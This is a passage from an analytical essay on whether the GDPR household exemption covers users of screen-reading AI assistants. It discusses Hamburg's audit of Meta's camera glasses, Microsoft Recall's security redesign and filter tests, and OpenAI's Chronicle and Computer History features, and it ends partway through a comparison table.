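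De Conca also doubts that making owners responsible would help their guests. An owner who cannot obtain the recordings cannot give a guest a copy. She writes that putting pressure on small users, in the hope of making large providers behave better, had produced no visible change at Facebook. She quotes another Advocate General, Michal Bobek, who warned in *Fashion ID* that "making everyone responsible means that no-one will in fact be responsible". She compares the owner with someone whose faulty kitchen appliance injures a visitor. Product liability law does not make the owner liable for the manufacturer's defect merely for buying and using the appliance. Guests would still have ordinary civil claims against an owner who misused the speaker, and criminal law would cover the worst cases.

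Van Mil and Quintais apply the CJEU's case law to Google Assistant, using an example in which Alice owns the speaker and her room-mate Bob asks it to play a song. They conclude that Alice is a joint controller for collecting Bob's data and possibly transmitting it, at least when the recording is not accidental, because she chose the assistant and left it on standby. Google alone is the controller for its own later use of the data. Alice can arguably rely on the household exemption, since nobody is making Bob's request public and the speaker is in her home. She would probably lose it if the assistant ran on her phone and recorded bystanders while she was out. As of 2022, they observed, the CJEU had never had to apply the exemption to such a case.

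Van Mil and Quintais disagree with De Conca less than it seems, because they describe where the existing judgments lead but dislike it almost as much as De Conca does. They support a proposal by the legal scholar Michèle Finck under which merely choosing a platform, or enabling someone else's processing, would not make a person a controller. De Conca thinks courts can already interpret the law in roughly this way. Van Mil and Quintais predict more convincingly what the CJEU would do, because *Fashion ID* and *Wirtschaftsakademie* also involved small users with no power to negotiate. De Conca replies that those users were businesses, and that the Court might treat private individuals more leniently.

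Her argument about accidental recording does not apply well to a screen. A guest's chatter is background noise to someone asking a speaker for a song, but Ana switches on an assistant with a memory because she wants it to remember what people have written to her. A preview of an unrelated message in the corner of a screenshot is more like the chatter. Ana may also have more control than a speaker's owner if her assistant lets her pause capture or delete what it has stored. Under existing case law, she therefore looks more like a joint controller than Alice does, which makes the exemption more important to her.

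### Van de Sloot's objections

Van de Sloot doubts that the exemption makes sense in its present form. He objects that the CJEU looks at where someone collected the data, although the law refers to the activity. The GDPR applies to a woman whose camera happens to film her neighbour walking past the house. She is apparently exempt if she emails a friend a detailed account of the neighbour limping by after an operation, though the email is more intrusive. Taken literally, a ban on collecting anything from outside the home would also cover a diary entry about a public event. In his view, the Court has come close to treating an activity as "personal" only if one does it alone.

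Van de Sloot also thinks both of the original reasons for the exemption have weakened. In the 1990s legislators pictured address books, whereas people now hold very sensitive data about each other and can send it to millions with a click. One of his examples is a man who uses private photographs to make a pornographic deepfake of his former girlfriend and tells his friends about it but does not share it. The GDPR does not apply until he distributes it, when it may be too late. But abolishing the exemption would require understaffed regulators to supervise private life, and van de Sloot recognises that this might be worse than keeping it.

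He leaves four options open: abolishing the exemption but giving relief for small and harmless uses, or basing it on personal purposes, on personal activities or on the private sphere. He considers the last perhaps the most elegant of the three rewordings. It would exempt data that is processed in someone's private sphere and stays there. For screen-reading assistants, this would probably make the location of the processing decisive, which it is not under current law. Software would qualify if it kept everything on Ana's laptop, but not if it sent her sister's email to a company's servers.

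### Ana's screen under the current law

The group chat with six friends is the easiest case for Ana, and she is very probably exempt. She is a private individual, nobody else sees the assistant's notes, the friends sent their messages to her, and none of it concerns her job. The recital lists correspondence as an example, and under *Ryneš* it stays exempt even when it touches on other people's lives.

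Any doubt comes from the word "incidentally", which the Court did not explain. Continuous capture copies everything the friends write, including what they say about people outside the chat, and the EDPB treats scale and frequency as relevant. A court could decide that building a searchable archive of other people is a separate activity from corresponding with them. It would then have to explain why people have not lost the exemption by using ordinary email programs, which store and index every message they receive. The national authorities seem to have favoured the user. In comments on a proposed EU law on electronic communications, which never took effect, they asked that the law allow messages to be analysed for services a user requests, such as keyword indexing and virtual assistants. They wanted this even for an individual's own use at work.

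The size of the chat could also matter. Van de Sloot asks whether an email to a thousand friends would still count as private, and nobody has settled the same question for a neighbourhood chat with 500 members.

The sister's email is also correspondence, and the diagnosis alone does not change that. *Ryneš* does not limit the protection of correspondence to harmless content, although a regulator who weighed the potential harm would take the diagnosis seriously. The exemption is less certain to apply when Ana uses the assistant to write to her manager. Revealing the diagnosis to one more person is far from publishing it, but the message has some connection to Ana's job, and the recital requires that there be no such connection. Still, asking for a day off to visit a sick relative seems personal in the ordinary sense. If the assistant posted the same news on a public page, *Lindqvist*, which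 also involved a remark about someone's health, would apply almost exactly.

The household exemption does not cover the spreadsheet of 40 clients, because Ana holds these records for her work. This is true whether the assistant runs on her laptop or in the cloud. The Advocate General in *Google Spain*, a 2014 case about search engines, suggested that even reading a newspaper on a tablet is processing, and that only private readers are exempt. On that view, an accountant who reads the financial pages for work would not be exempt. Few regulators would pursue the accountant, but a client list in an assistant's memory is a much more ordinary concern of data protection law. The controller will usually be Ana's employer, or Ana herself if she is self-employed. If she installed the assistant without her employer's permission, a regulator might hold her personally responsible.

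Continuous capture adds a difficulty because it puts all three items into one store. In *Ryneš*, a camera that partly covered public space lost the exemption for its whole operation, and the Court did not separate footage of the footpath from footage of the owner's doorway. If a court treated Ana's assistant the same way, one work document on the screen would take her entire archive out of the exemption, including her sister's email. Alternatively, it could assess each kind of processing separately, as the Court did for joint control in *Fashion ID*. Separate assessment seems fairer to people who use one laptop for everything, but the wording of *Ryneš* better supports treating the archive as a whole. No court has decided which approach applies to screen capture.

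### Where the processing happens

Sending the email to the provider's servers probably does not cost Ana her exemption. The company is a single outside recipient and not an indefinite audience. The recital's last sentence also assumes that a user can be exempt while a company processes data for her. Van Mil and Quintais reached their view of Alice on the basis that Google processed Bob's voice in the cloud. For the provider, though, the location makes a large difference:

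| What happens to the sister's email | The provider's likely role | The sister's position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| It stays on Ana's laptop | Probably neither controller nor processor | Probably no claim against Ana or the provider |
| The provider processes it on its servers, only to serve Ana | Processor | Few rights she can use directly, because most duties fall on a controller |
| The provider also uses it for its own purposes, such as improving its products | Controller for those purposes | Rights against the provider over that use |

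The bottom row is the best supported, because the data protection authorities have repeatedly said of social networks and connected devices that a user's exemption does not cover a company that processes the data for its own purposes.

The top row is debatable. The recital applies to "controllers or processors" that provide the means, so it may not cover a company that writes software and never receives the data. Recital 78 only encourages the makers of such products to take data protection into account. But the CJEU has held several times that a controller need not have access to the data. The provider may well decide what the software captures and how long it keeps the data, which De Conca says the owner of a speaker does not control. To be a controller, the provider would also have to help decide the purpose, and a company that gets nothing back from Ana's laptop can plausibly deny doing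 so.

Van de Sloot points out that, in the middle row, there is a processor but no controller if Ana is exempt and the provider only acts for her. The GDPR requires a processor to report a data breach to the controller, and people normally exercise their rights against the controller. The recital does not explain how either should work without one. If the sister asks the provider to delete the note about her diagnosis, the provider can reply that it acts only on Ana's instructions, and the GDPR does not require Ana to give any.

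## Meta's camera glasses and the Hamburg audit

In 2026, the data protection authority of Hamburg, a German city-state, had to apply the household exemption to the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, a consumer product with a built-in AI assistant. The glasses look like ordinary sunglasses but contain a camera and microphones. Wearers can take photographs and videos, or ask the assistant, Meta AI, about whatever they are looking at. On 10 September, the authority published a 53-page report that dealt mainly with the people around the wearer.

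### What the investigators took apart

*Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the tests. The investigators dismantled a first-generation pair (2023 model) and tried to read its memory chip. They also intercepted the traffic of the glasses' companion phone app, searched the data the app stores on the phone, and asked Meta for the records it keeps.

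The investigators could not get any data off the chip, and encryption hid most of the app's traffic. The one connection they could read sent Meta a persistent identifier and details about the phone each time the app synced. The investigators therefore learned little from these tests about what happens to a bystander's picture once it reaches Meta's servers.

The data on the phone was more informative, because the app logs every voice command and the text of the assistant's answer. If a wearer asks what the people at the next table are doing, the log presumably keeps a description of them even when the glasses save no photograph.

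The app's database also had four empty tables with names such as "face" and "face_group". The investigators concluded that no facial recognition was running. *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* (Nicolaus, 2026) reported that the glasses are designed for it, but table names alone can't prove that. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) more carefully notes that the tests did not confirm the suspicion. But *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR* (Rijo, 2026) mentions that the magazine WIRED and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in June that a recognition feature had briefly existed before Meta patched it. Such a feature would end the anonymity that bystanders usually have in a stranger's photograph.

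In Meta's favor, the audit found that the phrase "Hey Meta" activated the assistant almost only when the wearer said it. Similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis" occasionally set it off, but the assistant generally detected the error and stopped recording. Bystanders therefore have less reason to fear accidental recording than deliberate use.

### The recording light

A small light on the front of the glasses is meant to alert bystanders when the wearer is taking a picture or video. The investigators found that people can easily miss it, depending on distance, angle and lighting. They added that the light would not be enough even for someone who saw it, and that wearers would also have to inform people in another way, such as with a pictogram or by speaking to them.

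On the second-generation glasses, the light does not come on when the wearer is only talking to Meta AI about the surroundings. A bystander who knows what the light means could still wrongly conclude that the glasses are not picking her up.

The same light matters under a separate German law. According to Notebookcheck, the law bans the sale of devices that look like everyday objects and are intended to film or listen to people unnoticed. Offenders face a fine or up to two years in prison. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, can take such devices off the market, as it did in 2017 with a talking doll called Cayla. In August 2026, however, it declined to ban Meta's glasses. According to *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026), the regulator reasoned that the light makes recording recognisable.

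The two regulators were applying different laws, so both could be right about the outcome. A light might be enough to show that a device was not built for spying, but still not give each person the information that the GDPR requires. The regulators also disagree about whether people can see the light, and on that question Hamburg's published tests seem more persuasive than the network regulator's assurance.

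In August, HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers, and called for a ban on sales of the second-generation Wayfarer model (*Big Brother is watching*, 2026). It argues that people can hardly distinguish these glasses from the version without a camera.

### Two ways to lose the exemption

*Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (Krempl, 2026) summarises the Hamburg authority's position that wearers lose the household exemption if they film uninvolved people or allow Meta to train AI on their recordings.

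The first rule resembles *Ryneš*, in which a homeowner lost the exemption because his camera covered a public footpath. Hamburg's version depends more on the wearer's relationship to the people filmed. It allows a wearer to film close friends and family, but filming anyone else needs a legal basis, meaning one of the grounds on which the GDPR permits processing. The obvious ground is consent, but consent must be informed, and people who do not realise that the glasses are recording cannot give it. The authority accepts that a legitimate interest may justify filming without consent, but considers such cases rare. Bergt (2026) writes in *Umstrittene Geräte* that, as a result, hardly any lawful uses of the recording function remain.

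The second rule goes further than earlier decisions. Regulators had already said that a user's exemption does not protect a company that uses the data for its own purposes. Hamburg's regulator holds that the user loses the exemption as well, probably because it covers only "purely" personal activity, and a holiday video that also improves a company's product is not purely personal.

This reading of the word is reasonable but harsh on wearers. They get nothing from the training and cannot control how Meta does it, which is close to De Conca's argument against holding smart speaker owners responsible. If a product has training switched on by default, wearers could also lose the exemption without making a decision. The authority seems aware of this problem, since it wants Meta to improve the default settings as well as the design.

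### Why Meta cannot rely on consent or legitimate interest

Meta needs its own legal basis for training on the recordings, and the Hamburg authority concluded that Meta usually has none when the recordings contain other people's faces or voices. Meta cannot rely on consent because the wearer cannot accept its terms on behalf of a stranger, and the stranger has probably never seen them.

A company can process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people affected do not outweigh it. Building a better AI model can count as a legitimate interest. The last condition is the difficult one, and it takes into account what people can reasonably expect. Someone who passes a man in sunglasses does not expect images of her to be used to train an AI model, and she cannot object to recording she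 has not noticed. The EDPB reached a similar view in October and, according to Rijo, considered a legitimate interest in such training "particularly difficult to demonstrate".

German authorities accept this legal basis for some AI training. In May 2025, a court in Cologne allowed Meta to train on public data from its own platforms on the basis of legitimate interest, a decision the law firm Freshfields (2025) found convincing. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, told Computer Weekly that many other companies could probably rely on the same basis. The people who posted that data had at least chosen to make it public, unlike bystanders or Ana's sister, who sent her news to one person.

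### Whether wearers or companies must inform bystanders

The Hamburg authority expects wearers to inform the people they film. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), which is preliminary and not binding, places less of this responsibility on wearers. It encourages them to tell others about the glasses, but says a company that is a controller should not depend on its users to meet its own duties, including the duty to inform bystanders.

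The EDPB also describes the exemption more generously. Wearers keep it when they share a video only with a friend or relative, or use the glasses to translate a private conversation, but lose it when they post a video publicly or use the glasses for professional or political activities. None of these examples covers filming a stranger in the street and keeping the video, the case on which Hamburg and its critics disagree. The EDPB does say, citing *Ryneš*, that the exemption must be narrow.

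Putting the main duty on companies makes sense, because a wearer cannot make the glasses' light brighter. The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, has suggested brighter lights, sounds, distinctive designs and notifications on people's phones. Hamburg's demand still has some use, because only the wearer can explain to a worried person at the next table what the glasses are doing.

### The case for private purpose

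The German law firm Noerr published the most developed argument against Hamburg's approach, *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, in August 2026, before the audit. It was responding to Fuchs's threat of a ban. Noerr wrote that Fuchs had announced his intention to ban the glasses in public spaces, but Carey (2026), in *Meta Glasses Face Growing Privacy Scrutiny Across Europe*, reported only that he had said a ban could be possible.

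Noerr argues that courts and regulators have stretched *Ryneš* too far. That case concerned a fixed camera that filmed one area continuously and recorded everyone who passed, whereas people use glasses on the move, occasionally and socially. Noerr also notes that the exemption's text does not mention place, and concludes that someone filming a holiday with glasses should have the same freedom as someone using a phone. Place would remain one factor among several, such as the scale of the filming and how intrusive it is. Noerr accepts that voyeuristic filming, targeting individuals and filming people indiscriminately would not qualify.

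The argument from the wording is good, and it explains why nobody prosecutes parents for filming a school play. Van de Sloot makes a similar complaint about the Court's focus on where someone collects data. But the Court did not limit its reasoning in *Ryneš* to fixed cameras, so lower courts would have to be somewhat bold to read the judgment as Noerr does.

Noerr also thinks the law should consider what society in 2026 accepts as private. It compares the dispute with the German protests against Google Street View, which led Google to blur buildings on request. Hamburg's authority has since ended automatic blurring. That history is a reason not to panic about new cameras, though people may well care less about a picture of their house than one of their face.

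Noerr responds to the objection that glasses film covertly by saying that an onlooker cannot always tell whether someone with a phone is reading or filming. This is true, but a person filming with a phone usually has to point it at the subject, while glasses point wherever the wearer looks, whether or not they are recording.

### Guidance in other countries

Noerr contrasts Germany with four countries whose data protection authorities have chosen to give guidance. It summarises their positions as follows:

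| Country | Message to wearers |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Glasses are comparable to phones. People may generally film in public, and the GDPR becomes relevant if they share the recordings with a wider audience |
| France | The GDPR applies to connected glasses in principle, and wearers should know the risks and safeguards |
| Austria | The technology is new, and users should inform themselves about the risks first |
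| Latvia | The law does not prohibit filming in public with glasses, but wearers should consider personal data and the legal bases for processing it |

None of the four proposes a ban, but only Sweden clearly supports Noerr's view of the exemption. France starts from the assumption that the GDPR applies, which is closer to Hamburg's view. Latvia's advice about legal bases would be unnecessary if private wearers were always exempt. Austria's advice could fit either view. A wearer could therefore get quite different official advice about filming in the street in Stockholm and in Hamburg, although both cities are subject to the GDPR.

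Germany is also considering narrower restrictions. A motion in Hamburg's parliament, which the EDPB mentions in a footnote, would ban smart glasses from public transport and swimming pools. Such a ban is easier to enforce than a consent rule because pool staff only have to recognise the glasses, not work out whether they are recording. On 20 November, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, considered a law against digital violence that would probably cover smart glasses. Five days later, *Smart Glasses* (Bergt, 2026) reported that consumer advocates were going to court. The federation of German consumer organisations has sued the company that sells the Ray-Ban glasses over its notices to customers and opened separate proceedings against Meta (iBusiness, *Smart Glasses*, 2026).

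### What Germans think of the glasses

Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026) reports a representative survey of Germans aged 16 and over, in which 43% had used smart glasses or would like to. But 76% did not want others to record them with such glasses, and 82% thought it important that the glasses clearly show when they are recording. If these percentages describe the same respondents, at least 19% had used the glasses or would like to, but did not want others to record them with a pair.

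Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, commissioned the survey and opposes a general ban on the glasses (*Träger von Smart Glasses nicht unter Generalverdacht stellen*, 2026). The 43% figure supports Bitkom's position and includes people who are merely interested, so it warrants some caution. The other two figures are more credible because they are inconvenient for the industry. They also agree with a French survey from January 2026, cited by Poland's data protection authority, UODO, in which 67% of respondents saw smart glasses as a threat to privacy.

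The figures are also a problem for Noerr. If the exemption should follow what society accepts, a survey in which three-quarters of people said they do not want to be recorded is evidence for a narrow exemption. Noerr could answer that people would say the same about phones, which they tolerate anyway.

### Bystanders in an American lawsuit

Two Swedish newspapers reported that human contractors had reviewed intimate footage from Meta's glasses. Meta then faced a US federal class action over what happens to recordings after it receives them, and an inquiry by the British regulator, according to *Meta Faces UK And US Investigations Over AI Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns*.

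In September 2026, the plaintiffs in an American lawsuit over the glasses added a class of bystanders, so that a few people could sue on behalf of many others whom the glasses had captured. Meta can argue that wearers agreed to its terms, but this defence is much weaker against people who never had an account or bought the product. However, a bystander who did not notice the glasses may be unable to prove that she belongs to the class.

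### From glasses to screens

Hamburg's demand for a pictogram or a spoken warning has an equivalent on a screen. Ana could tell the group chat about her assistant or mention it in her email signature. Her sister would see the signature only when Ana wrote to her, perhaps after the email about the diagnosis had arrived. Only one of the signals Talus suggests, a notification on the other person's phone, could work at a distance. To send one, the messaging app would need to detect that an assistant was reading its window.

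On Hamburg's reading, Ana could lose the exemption, even for her group chat and her sister's email, if she leaves on a setting that lets the provider train its models on what the assistant captures. This would give users a good reason to turn the setting off, but only if they knew about the rule. The rule would also make Ana answerable to her sister for training that benefits someone else.

If private purpose decides the matter, as Noerr reads it, Ana can ask an assistant to summarise one chat as freely as she can photograph a birthday party. Noerr's reading would help her less with an assistant that captures her screen continuously, because such an assistant records indiscriminately. Noerr distinguishes glasses from the camera in *Ryneš* on the ground that people do not usually film with glasses continuously and indiscriminately.

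Bitkom's guide separates recording from mere processing and stresses that a sensor does not automatically record. This distinction is useful because an assistant that reads a window, answers one question and discards the text leaves no archive for anyone to search later. But the GDPR covers both. The EDPB gives an example without lasting recording, in which a company's AI analyses a picture from the glasses to tell the wearer about the surroundings. If other people appear in the picture, the company may be a controller.

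If the same holds for screenshots, a provider that processes the sister's email on its servers would be more than Ana's processor, even if it used the email only to answer Ana. The sister could then exercise her rights against the provider directly. That would close the gap van de Sloot found, in which nobody is responsible because the user is exempt and the provider is only a processor. But the sister would still have to find out that the assistant had read her email. A warning that appears only when software saves a screenshot would not tell her. Similarly, the light on Meta's newer glasses stays off while the assistant describes the people in front of the wearer.

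## Microsoft Recall

Much of the argument over Meta's glasses is about what Meta does with the recordings it receives. Microsoft Recall mostly avoids that problem because its screenshots stay on the user's computer. Recall is therefore a good test of how much third parties benefit when an assistant keeps their information on the device.

### How Recall works

Microsoft calls the pictures snapshots. The 2024 version took one every five seconds if the screen had changed, according to heise online's *Microsoft's AI assistant Recall is a security risk*. Microsoft's current documentation for administrators gives no interval, but Recall still takes a snapshot only when the screen has changed since the last one. Recall needs a Copilot+ PC, a newer type of Windows computer with a chip for running AI models.

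Models on the PC recognise the text and images in each snapshot and convert them into vectors, lists of numbers that software can use to compare meanings. Recall keeps the vectors in what Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) calls a semantic index. Ana can therefore search for "bad news from my sister" and might find the email about the diagnosis even if it contains none of those words. Recall also saves the time, the window's title and how long the user spent in the app. The title of a chat window often includes the other person's name.

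When Ana opens an old snapshot, she can copy text from it or send a picture from it to another app. Recall does not record sound or continuous video.

By default, Windows reserves 25 GB for snapshots on a computer with 256 GB of storage, 75 GB on one with 512 GB, and 150 GB on one with a terabyte or more. Recall deletes the oldest snapshots when the space runs out, so a captured message stays until newer snapshots take its place, unless someone sets a time limit or deletes it. Users can set a limit, and administrators of work computers can choose one of 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. Users can also delete a period of time, everything from one app or website, or anything they find in a search.

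### From announcement to redesign

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June. Microsoft described Recall as optional, but setup would have turned it on unless the user changed the setting.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont ran an early copy of Recall and published his findings in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* (2024). Recall wrote all the text it recognised into a database that was readable whenever the user was logged in. Beaumont could open the database from another account on the same PC. He also ran ordinary password-stealing malware against Recall. Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to respond, and by then his Recall data had been stolen. The text from several days of work took up only about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could copy months of it in seconds.

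On 7 June 2024, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised more encryption. Six days later it withdrew Recall from the June launch, as Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) records. It published a new security design in September, then released Recall to volunteer testers late in the year and to all owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run Recall, and only some of their owners will have switched it on.

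In February 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported that Microsoft was rethinking Recall. Overclock3D's *We win?* quotes Windows Central's sources as saying that Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form and might change or rename it. Microsoft had not confirmed this, and its support pages still label Recall a preview.

By October, Microsoft was testing an app called Context Vault, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* (2026). The app offers a similar search, but users add content by hand and it takes no automatic snapshots. This would be an improvement for Ana's sister, because Ana would have to decide to add the email, knowing what was in it.

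### Whom the protections protect

The redesigned Recall has seven main protections:

| Protection | Whom it mainly protects | What a third party gains |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in: Recall saves nothing until the user agrees | The user | Fewer of the people she writes to run Recall |
| Encryption of snapshots and the index | The user, against thieves and other accounts on the PC | The same people cannot read her messages |
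| A secure enclave, an isolated area of memory where Recall decrypts and searches the data | The user, against malware | Malware has more difficulty reaching her messages |
| Windows Hello, which checks the user's face, fingerprint or PIN | The user, against other people at the PC | Protection from the same people, unless they know the PIN |
| A filter that skips snapshots showing passwords, card numbers or national ID numbers | Anyone whose numbers are on the screen, usually the user | Protection for such numbers, but not for ordinary messages |
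| Exclusion of apps and websites | Whoever the user has in mind | Good protection in an excluded app, if the user thinks of it |
| Administrators' policies, which can ban or limit Recall | The organisation | Good protection for clients and colleagues |

Most of these protections guard the user against intruders, and none lets a sender find out about Recall, refuse it or delete what it has saved. The icon that shows when Recall is saving snapshots appears on the user's own taskbar.

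Third parties still benefit from the security measures. If a burglar cannot read Ana's snapshots, her sister's email in them is protected too. The first version of Recall would have exposed both. But the sister may worry less about burglars than about people close to Ana. In *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature*, Meyer (2024) points out that families often share computers and logins, and quotes the security expert Eva Galperin, who warned about domestic abuse. If a friend writes to someone who is planning to leave a violent partner, and the partner knows the PIN, deleting the messages may not hide them.

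Exclusions can do much more for third parties, because they stop the capture. In Microsoft's early internal tests, some people excluded communication apps or Teams calls. Microsoft presents this as being for the user's own comfort, but it also keeps the other people in the call from being captured. Excluding email is harder if Ana reads it in a browser. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* warns that parts of an excluded website can still appear in snapshots, for example in a tab that is not in front. Users can exclude individual websites only in Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome.

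Administrators' policies are the best protection for Ana's 40 clients. On a computer that her employer manages, Recall is absent by default and Ana cannot install it herself. An employer that allows Recall can still exclude the client database. It can also connect Recall to data-loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material and removes only the window containing it from a snapshot. Apps can also pass Recall a label that marks a document as sensitive. The University of Pennsylvania's security office advised its administrators to disable Recall, calling the risk "substantial and unacceptable", according to The BL:UF. None of this helps if Ana keeps the spreadsheet on her own laptop, where she decides whether to use Recall.

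Software can therefore refuse capture to protect someone other than the user. Recall also leaves out films and other material with digital rights management, the technology that publishers use to prevent copying. This automatically protects the copyright owner of a film on Ana's screen, but not her sister. Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows* reports that when Beaumont examined Recall again in April 2025, he found that apps had no way to opt out. Signal has since used the same technique that protects films to block snapshots of its chats.

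### What the filter missed

In December 2024, Avram Piltch tested Recall's sensitive-information filter for the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. He typed a card number, a username and a password into Notepad, with the words "Capital One Visa" beside the number, and Recall saved them. It also saved a loan application containing a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number, and a web form he had built that asked for a credit card number. Most of the details were invented, but the results were the same with a real card number. Recall did leave out the card details at two online shops. Microsoft said it would keep improving the filter and asked users to report what it missed.

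Piltch tested Recall again in August 2025, this time for The Register. The BL:UF reports that the filter left out a bank's account and routing numbers and card details on Microsoft's own shopping site, but Recall saved the bank's balance and deposit screens. PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* adds that the filter usually worked when certain keywords were present. The two tests used different material, so they don't show how much the filter improved between them. In both, the filter was helpful on familiar pages and unreliable elsewhere.

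Piltch was looking for leaks of the user's own details, but the loan application matters for third parties too. An employee with such a form on screen is usually looking at a customer's Social Security number, and there is no reason to think the filter would catch that more reliably. If the filter had worked, it would also have protected the other details in the snapshot, because Recall discards the whole snapshot when it detects something sensitive.

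Even a perfect version of this filter would do little for Ana's sister, because her email has no recognisable format as a card number does. It is ordinary prose, and whether it is private depends on who wrote it and why. The group chat is even harder to filter, since a friend's confession might appear between two messages about dinner.

### Messages that should have disappeared

Beaumont found that the first version of Recall kept messages after the user had deleted them from email, WhatsApp, Signal or Teams. It also kept messages that their senders had set to disappear.

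Beaumont repeated the experiment on the redesigned Recall in April 2025, and Landymore quotes the result in *Microsoft’s AI Secretly Copying All Your Private Messages*. He sent someone a self-deleting message with an unpublished photograph of a famous friend. Recall captured the photograph and indexed it under the friend's name. A model may have recognised the friend's face, or the name may have been on the screen.

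Recall captured the message on Beaumont's own PC, where he could have excluded the messaging app. He reasoned that it would also have captured the message on the recipient's PC, where he had no control over it. He must be right, since Recall processes whatever is on the screen. The friend in the photograph, who neither sent nor received the message, would have had no control on either PC.

Beaumont advises people to check whether the other person has Recall enabled before discussing anything sensitive. This is sensible for a single conversation with a friend, but in Ana's group chat, each member would have to ask six people, and any of them could turn on Recall the following week.

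### Getting into the store

The redesign made Recall's data harder to steal. In December 2024, Piltch tried and failed to open the database and the snapshot files. But he could open Recall itself with a four-digit PIN, even from another computer through TeamViewer, a remote-control program. Microsoft allows the PIN so that users with a broken camera or fingerprint reader do not lose their data. In 2026 a security researcher showed that he could still reach the stored data, and Microsoft replied that this was "consistent with intended protections and existing controls", according to The BL:UF.

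Microsoft's reply makes sense if the protections are meant to keep out people who cannot sign in as the user. For Ana's sister, it means her email is about as safe as everything else on Ana's laptop, and she has no say in how carefully Ana looks after the laptop.

### What regulators asked

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, contacted Microsoft within days of the announcement. The ICO (2024) said it was making enquiries "to understand the safeguards in place to protect user privacy". It expected companies to be transparent with users, process personal data only as needed for a specific purpose, and reduce risks to people's "rights and freedoms" before releasing a product.

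Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the main enforcer of the GDPR against Microsoft, told Meyer that it had also asked for information. Neither regulator appears to have published a conclusion.

The public discussion was almost entirely about the user. Meyer cites a lawyer who said Microsoft would need a lawful basis to record and display "the user's personal information". Meyer doubted that Microsoft could rely on consent if it switched Recall on by default. Making Recall opt-in largely answered that objection, but Ana still cannot consent on her sister's behalf.

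The ICO's wording could have supported a wider enquiry, because "rights and freedoms" belong to everyone whose data is on the screen. The requirement of a specific purpose is also a problem for Recall, which saves other people's messages in case the user wants them one day. But these duties fall on a controller, and Microsoft can plausibly deny being one. Beaumont warned organisations that they, not Microsoft, would be responsible for customer data in Recall. The household exemption probably means that no one is responsible for private correspondence in Recall.

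### How far local storage helps

Microsoft's best argument is that Recall gives nobody new access to the data. Microsoft says that snapshots never go to it or to other companies, that it does not use them to train AI, and that other users of the PC, including administrators, cannot see them. In terms of contextual integrity, Ana is still the recipient of the sister's email. OpenAI could not make the same argument for Chronicle, because Chronicle is cloud-based.

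Local storage greatly benefits third parties. Contractors reportedly reviewed footage from Meta's glasses, but no contractor can review the sister's email, and a breach at Microsoft cannot expose it. If she is mainly afraid that a company will learn about her diagnosis, local storage gives her nearly all the protection she could want. The extra copy on the laptop also adds little risk, because the email was already in Ana's mailbox.

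In 2024, the Windows Central journalist Zac Bowden responded to the outrage over the first version of Recall by writing that all of a user's files are readable while the PC is in use, and that most people do not constantly worry about malware stealing them. The blog post *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall* (2024) quotes him and answers that Recall also contains things the user has deleted or never saved.

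A friend sets her messages in the group chat to disappear after a day. She trusts Ana to read them but does not want them on Ana's laptop next month. Keeping the messages only on the laptop does not help her, because she wanted them to disappear from it.

Suppose a client asks Ana's employer to erase his record, and the employer deletes his row from the spreadsheet. If the employer allows Recall, old snapshots of the row may remain on Ana's work laptop, and Microsoft prevents administrators from looking for them. This restriction protects Ana from spying by her employer, but it makes the client's request harder to carry out. The employer can ask Ana to find and delete the snapshots, wait for them to expire, or turn off saving, which deletes every snapshot on the machine.

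Local storage is also only the default. In the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), users can export their snapshots to apps and websites they trust. They can export the past week, the past month or everything, or continuously export new snapshots. On work computers, export is off unless an administrator allows it. To export from her own laptop, Ana has to confirm her identity and give the recipient a code to unlock the files. If she chooses continuous export, Windows reminds her every 30 days that it is on. The export also includes messages from her sister and her friends, who get no reminder.

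## OpenAI's Chronicle, Computer History and Messages plugin

In 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT three new ways to read what is on a Mac. At least two of them depend on OpenAI's servers, whereas Microsoft Recall processes its snapshots on the user's PC.

Chronicle took screenshots so that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could remember what the user had been doing. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex, a Recall-like memory feature* dates Chronicle to 20 April. On 13 August, OpenAI replaced it with Computer History, which uses the accessibility interface instead of screenshots. According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*, OpenAI says it rebuilt the system and did not just rename it. A week later, the company added an Apple Messages plugin, which searches the conversations stored on a Mac when the user asks about them.

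| | Chronicle | Computer History | Messages plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Screenshots and the text in them | Clicks, typing, app switches and on-screen text | Stored text conversations |
| When | Continuously, unless paused | Continuously, unless paused | When a request calls for messages |
| Where processing happens | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's servers | On the Mac by default, according to OpenAI, but see below |
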